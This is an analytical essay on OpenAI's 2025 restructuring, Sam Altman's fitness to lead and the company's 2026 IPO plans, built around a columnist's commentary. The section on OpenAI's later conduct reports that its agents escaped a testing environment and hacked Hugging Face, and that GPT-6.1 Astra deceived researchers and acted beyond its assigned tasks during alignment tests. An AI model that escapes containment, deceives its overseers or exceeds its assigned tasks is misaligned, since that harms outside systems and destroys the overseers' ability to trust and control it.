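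Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The newsletter Obsolete obtained the letter and published an analysis, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, which concluded that the company most feared anything that would slow its fundraising. According to a summary of the article, critics worried that although the charity could fire the corporation's directors, it would lose direct ownership and day-to-day control.

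The open letter's organisers also objected to the change in directors' duties. In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing operating agreement required directors to put the mission ahead of investors, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no such duty. A charity could therefore appoint every director, and the law would still allow them to make trade-offs it would have forbidden before.

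### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competing AI company, fought it in court for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. OpenAI also responded publicly with *The truth Elon left out*, which includes notes of early conversations in which Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed alternatives to a pure charity. Sutskever disliked pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary corporation, which would not be "beholden" to anything, and preferred a new entity tied to the mission. Musk agreed and was interested in a "B-corp", a company with social as well as commercial aims. He added that he would not shut down the nonprofit, which "should still exist in some form".

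OpenAI chose which notes to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit. Even so, the notes make it difficult for Musk to argue that any for-profit form would have betrayed what the founders agreed. They are less useful as a defence of the December plan, because the founders were discussing a company bound by the mission. Sutskever's objection to an ordinary corporation resembled the one OpenAI's critics later made to the attorneys general.

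### The deal of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Altman did not receive the stake the press had predicted.

Fortune (2026) confused owning shares with appointing directors when it wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control". In most companies, shareholders elect the board and each share carries a vote, but OpenAI gave the Foundation a separate right to appoint and remove all of the Group's directors. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does but cannot appoint any directors.

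The Foundation did give up a great deal of money if OpenAI turns out to be extremely profitable. Under the 2019 terms, it would have received everything left after investors reached their caps. Suppose those caps added up to $500 billion. If OpenAI eventually produced $400 billion for its owners, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old terms, whereas a 26 per cent share would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI produced $2 trillion, the Foundation would have received $1.5 trillion under the old terms and would receive $520 billion under the new ones. With these figures, the new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI produces less than about $676 billion, and worse if it produces more.

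The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference. The exchange may be sensible for a charity that wants to be sure of funding its programmes. But OpenAI created the cap in case AGI produced an unheard-of fortune, and if that happens, the public's share will now be much smaller.

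The attorneys general obtained several safety conditions, which Kathy Jennings of Delaware listed when she announced that she would not object to the deal. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the Group's board, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who was also not on that board.

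These conditions partly answer the objection about directors' duties. A director who votes to delay a dangerous model does not have to justify the cost to investors. But many decisions that affect safety look like ordinary business. When OpenAI's leaders refused the superalignment team's requests for computing power, they could have called it either a safety decision or a budget decision. Under the new rules, they could take profits into account only if it was a budget decision. The old agreement put the mission first in both cases.

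The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. When the deal closed, every Group director also sat on the Foundation's board, and Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not on the Group's. The Foundation's power to remove the Group's directors was therefore largely a power those directors held over themselves. Directors who serve on both boards can still vote to dismiss Altman, but an independent Foundation board would be more likely to notice when the Group's directors had become too close to him.

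Lee relied on Reuters for the news that the nonprofit would lose control, and he described the plan accurately. He inferred that the change would prevent another dismissal. Legally, that has not held up, because the Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors, which it was supposed to lose. The attorneys general and the people who lobbied them had a lot to do with this. In practice, Lee may turn out to be right. The directors had legal power in 2023 but gave in, and OpenAI has since become far more dependent on outside money, so a board that tried again would probably face even more pressure.

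OpenAI also edited its mission statement, though not quite as Lee had, dropping the word "safely" in a tax filing that came out in November 2025. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim connects the cut with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profit. Fortune counted six changes to the mission statement in nine filings.

The word's absence from the tax form matters less legally than the conditions OpenAI had accepted only weeks before the filing came out. A state attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks a condition about releasing unsafe models, while the form is mainly evidence of how the charity describes itself. But OpenAI chose the form's wording, whereas it accepted the conditions when it needed the attorneys general to allow the deal.

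## April 2026: Sam Altman as a risk to OpenAI's stock market listing

By spring 2026, OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO). It had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, more than five times its October 2024 valuation, and a listing might value it at over $1 trillion. Lee wrote *Altman Is His Own Risk Factor in OpenAI's Mega-IPO* for potential investors. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a website for financial advisers, republished the column in full.

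*The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night* (Lee, 2025) began with Altman's half-joking remark that he had not slept well since ChatGPT came out, and with reports of mentally unwell people turning to the chatbot. By April 2026, Lee counted Altman among the company's problems.

### From a safety complaint to an investor's worry

An American company that wants to list its shares must file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Part of it lists the risk factors, the main things that could make the shares a bad investment, such as a pending lawsuit or dependence on a single supplier. Investors who lose money can sue if the company left out an important risk, so lawyers tend to make the list long.

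Lee thought OpenAI's documents were unlikely to mention Altman as a risk. They may well warn that losing him would hurt the business, as companies often do about their chief executives, but Lee was worried about what would happen if Altman stayed. Lee called him "highly unpredictable and prone to falsehoods", which no company is likely to say in a document meant to sell shares.

Lee devoted one paragraph of the column to safety. In it, he called the superalignment promises hollow and wrote that Altman's hard-charging approach was a poor fit for such a disruptive technology.

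Lee did not explain why a shareholder should mind. Plenty of investors like a competitive chief executive, and computing power that OpenAI does not use for safety research is available for products. The better reason for concern is that a chief executive who misleads his board about safety may also mislead shareholders about costs. They would depend on him for the facts, much as the directors did in 2023. A serious accident could also be very expensive, though Lee did not make that argument.

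Most of the column is about focus. Lee recalled Steve Jobs telling an audience in 1997 that focusing meant saying no, and doubted that Altman could say it. OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, because it was not worth the resources. Its Stargate data centre project had run into problems, and the device it had announced with the designer Jony Ive had not yet appeared. Google was supplying the model for Apple's improved Siri assistant. Anthropic's coding tool was more popular than OpenAI's, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had just overtaken OpenAI's. Lee warned in a footnote that the analysts had to rely on selective disclosures and press reports, and that the two companies counted revenue differently.

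None of these was a safety failure. If Altman had dropped the video app and put everything into coding tools, the investors Lee describes would have had less to complain about, but the safety researchers might have been no better off. A more single-minded race against Anthropic could even have left them worse off. Both the safety complaint and the business complaint involve doubt about whether anyone can rely on Altman, so the column depends heavily on the evidence for that doubt.

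### The New Yorker profile and OpenAI's white paper

Most of the evidence came from a 16,000-word profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which The New Yorker published on Monday, April 6. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, an interview for the legal website Lawfare (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), describes the profile as covering how Altman has sold OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. The interviewer in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* said the two reporters saw Altman's firing in November 2023, which they call "the blip", as a key to the problems with his leadership.

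Lee picked out parts of the profile that are less well known than Sutskever's seventy pages of Slack messages. One was that OpenAI had never published a full investigation of Altman's firing and perhaps had never written one. Lee also called Altman "conveniently forgetful" for saying he could not recall several conversations that Lee thought anyone would remember, including confrontations with co-founders about dropping key safety pledges. Altman gave the same answer about an apparently fabricated statement to the US government on China's AI plans.

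Altman's statement that he does not remember these episodes is hard to disprove, and he has sat through many meetings since 2015. But it is not a denial, so the other witnesses' accounts are largely unanswered. Some of those who have questioned his honesty had fallen out with him, and Sutskever now runs a competing company. Sutskever's messages are useful because they predate that rivalry, although he selected them to make a case.

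Lee conceded that the reporting "falls short of identifying scandal", which weakens his claim about the shares. Investors had known since 2023 that a board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and they still bought into OpenAI at $852 billion. The profile added many details to that accusation. Some people closer to the company were uneasy, however. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) highlighted the profile's report that several executives connected to OpenAI had floated replacing Altman with Fidji Simo, who ran much of its business.

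OpenAI released its 13-page white paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on the same Monday. It is mainly about how governments should prepare for superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) listed a public wealth fund, welfare programmes that could respond quickly, and faster work on the electricity grid. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* added shorter working weeks, benefits that workers could take from job to job, and a requirement that data centres cover their own energy costs. According to a post on the forum europe.pub, OpenAI also promised in the paper to be open about risks and accepted the need to watch for AI systems that evade human control.

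OpenAI described its proposals as a starting point. Its page introducing them, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June 9 the company had received more than 400 responses. Some critics told Goldman (2026), writing in Fortune, that the ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, read the paper in light of the pressures of the coming IPO and called it another attempt by OpenAI to present itself as humanity's responsible guide.

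Lee wrote that the release "seemed timed to counteract" the fears in the profile. OpenAI knew that the profile was coming, since Altman had given the reporters interviews. But the company had published a similar policy paper within the previous two years, and the shared date may be a coincidence. Lee had better grounds for predicting that the paper would not come close to settling those fears. Even a good proposal for a public wealth fund gives a reader who doubts Altman's word no way to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

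### How OpenAI behaved afterwards

The complaint that Altman puts competition ahead of safety is easiest to test when safety requires OpenAI to give something up, as it did several times in 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Deepa Seetharaman reported on September 1 that the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

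On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. In response, the company delayed the release, expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened the protections against such use.

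OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on September 28 that it would not release the model. Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cited a Wall Street Journal account that during those tests the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch Astra in October and had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

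OpenAI's decision to hold back a stronger, almost finished product despite fierce competition is the best evidence against the complaint that Lee repeated in April. OpenAI also had business reasons to do so, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or opens applications without permission. The sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models that same month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A failed alignment test can evidently stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when the company has other new models to sell.

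In November OpenAI described its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It keeps models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds further safeguards before outsiders get access. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. That is plausible after the events of August and September, but outsiders cannot verify it because they don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released its models.

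Outside assessors may be more useful to anyone who shares Lee's doubts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

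Some limits are reasonable, because a report might otherwise reveal a security flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed. But each organisation agrees its scope with the company. If that scope leaves out budgets, the assessors can't check whether OpenAI keeps a promise like the one it made to the superalignment team. A delay would also matter more just before a share sale, when investors would most want to read the findings.

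### The listing moves to 2027

Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a listed company, although he was in some ways excited for OpenAI to go public (Fortune, 2025). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, was then aiming for a listing in 2027. Lee cited a later report in The Information that she and Altman disagreed over the timing and that she did not think OpenAI would be ready in 2026. He asked how Altman could expect investors to follow him if he could not agree with his own finance chief.

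CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI filed its draft documents in June. The company announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (2026). The regulator reviews a confidential draft in private, and the company doesn't have to publish it until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. Lee's prediction about what the risk factors would leave out therefore remains untested.

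Reports of a delay appeared later that month. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The New York Times reported that OpenAI was also thinking about the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. In September Altman gave a different reason, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, also reported that markets were not the cause.

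Both explanations may be true. The rogue agents and the talk of slowing development were real, and they would have made a share sale awkward. But the press had already reported commercial reasons for the delay, so the delay is weak evidence that Altman gave up money for safety. Friar got roughly the timetable she had wanted, so the disagreement that Lee presented as a warning sign seems to have been settled in favor of the more cautious view.

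Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because, at moments like this, it had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Two years earlier he had been planning to end the charity's control. If he means what he said in September, OpenAI might put its mission first and earn less, a risk to buyers of the shares that Lee did not discuss. The OpenAI Foundation's committee could impose such a decision by blocking a release, whatever Altman wanted.

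### One man, one company or the whole industry

The magazine Jacobin and the commentator Aronoff have objected that focusing on Altman's character distracts from regulation. Neither was answering Lee, but the objection applies to his column, whose most concrete remedy is for Altman to consider whether he is the best person for the job. A successor would face the same competitors and need just as much money. Farrow seems to accept part of the objection. In Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, he suggested that the real story was not only about one executive.

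Character still matters while the rules are weak, because a company's voluntary promises are only as reliable as the people who make them. Lee also tied his complaint to a share listing, where the law already requires companies to disclose information. He wrote that the filings should allow the first true comparison of how OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. But a prospectus protects investors, and it may include little about a danger that falls mostly on other people.

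Lee generally treats OpenAI's difficulties as specific to the company rather than shared by the AI industry. In April he also wrote about an "OpenAI bubble", and his risk-factor column set several of OpenAI's setbacks beside the successes of Google and Anthropic. He was similarly calm about the industry in September, when investors feared that a slowdown in AI development would hurt chipmakers. Lee answered that AI companies would still need all their data centres, "and then some".

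By then the companies were asking for a slowdown. Altman suggested that the leading developers might be close to a pact, and OpenAI promised to push for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Lee had dismissed the white paper, but in his September 15 column on a possible agreement between the United States and China, he called this a "pivotal moment" and blamed President Trump for refusing to acknowledge it. He thought the refusal had probably ended any hope of progress at Trump's coming summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Lee now wanted a government to act, which replacing Altman would not have achieved.
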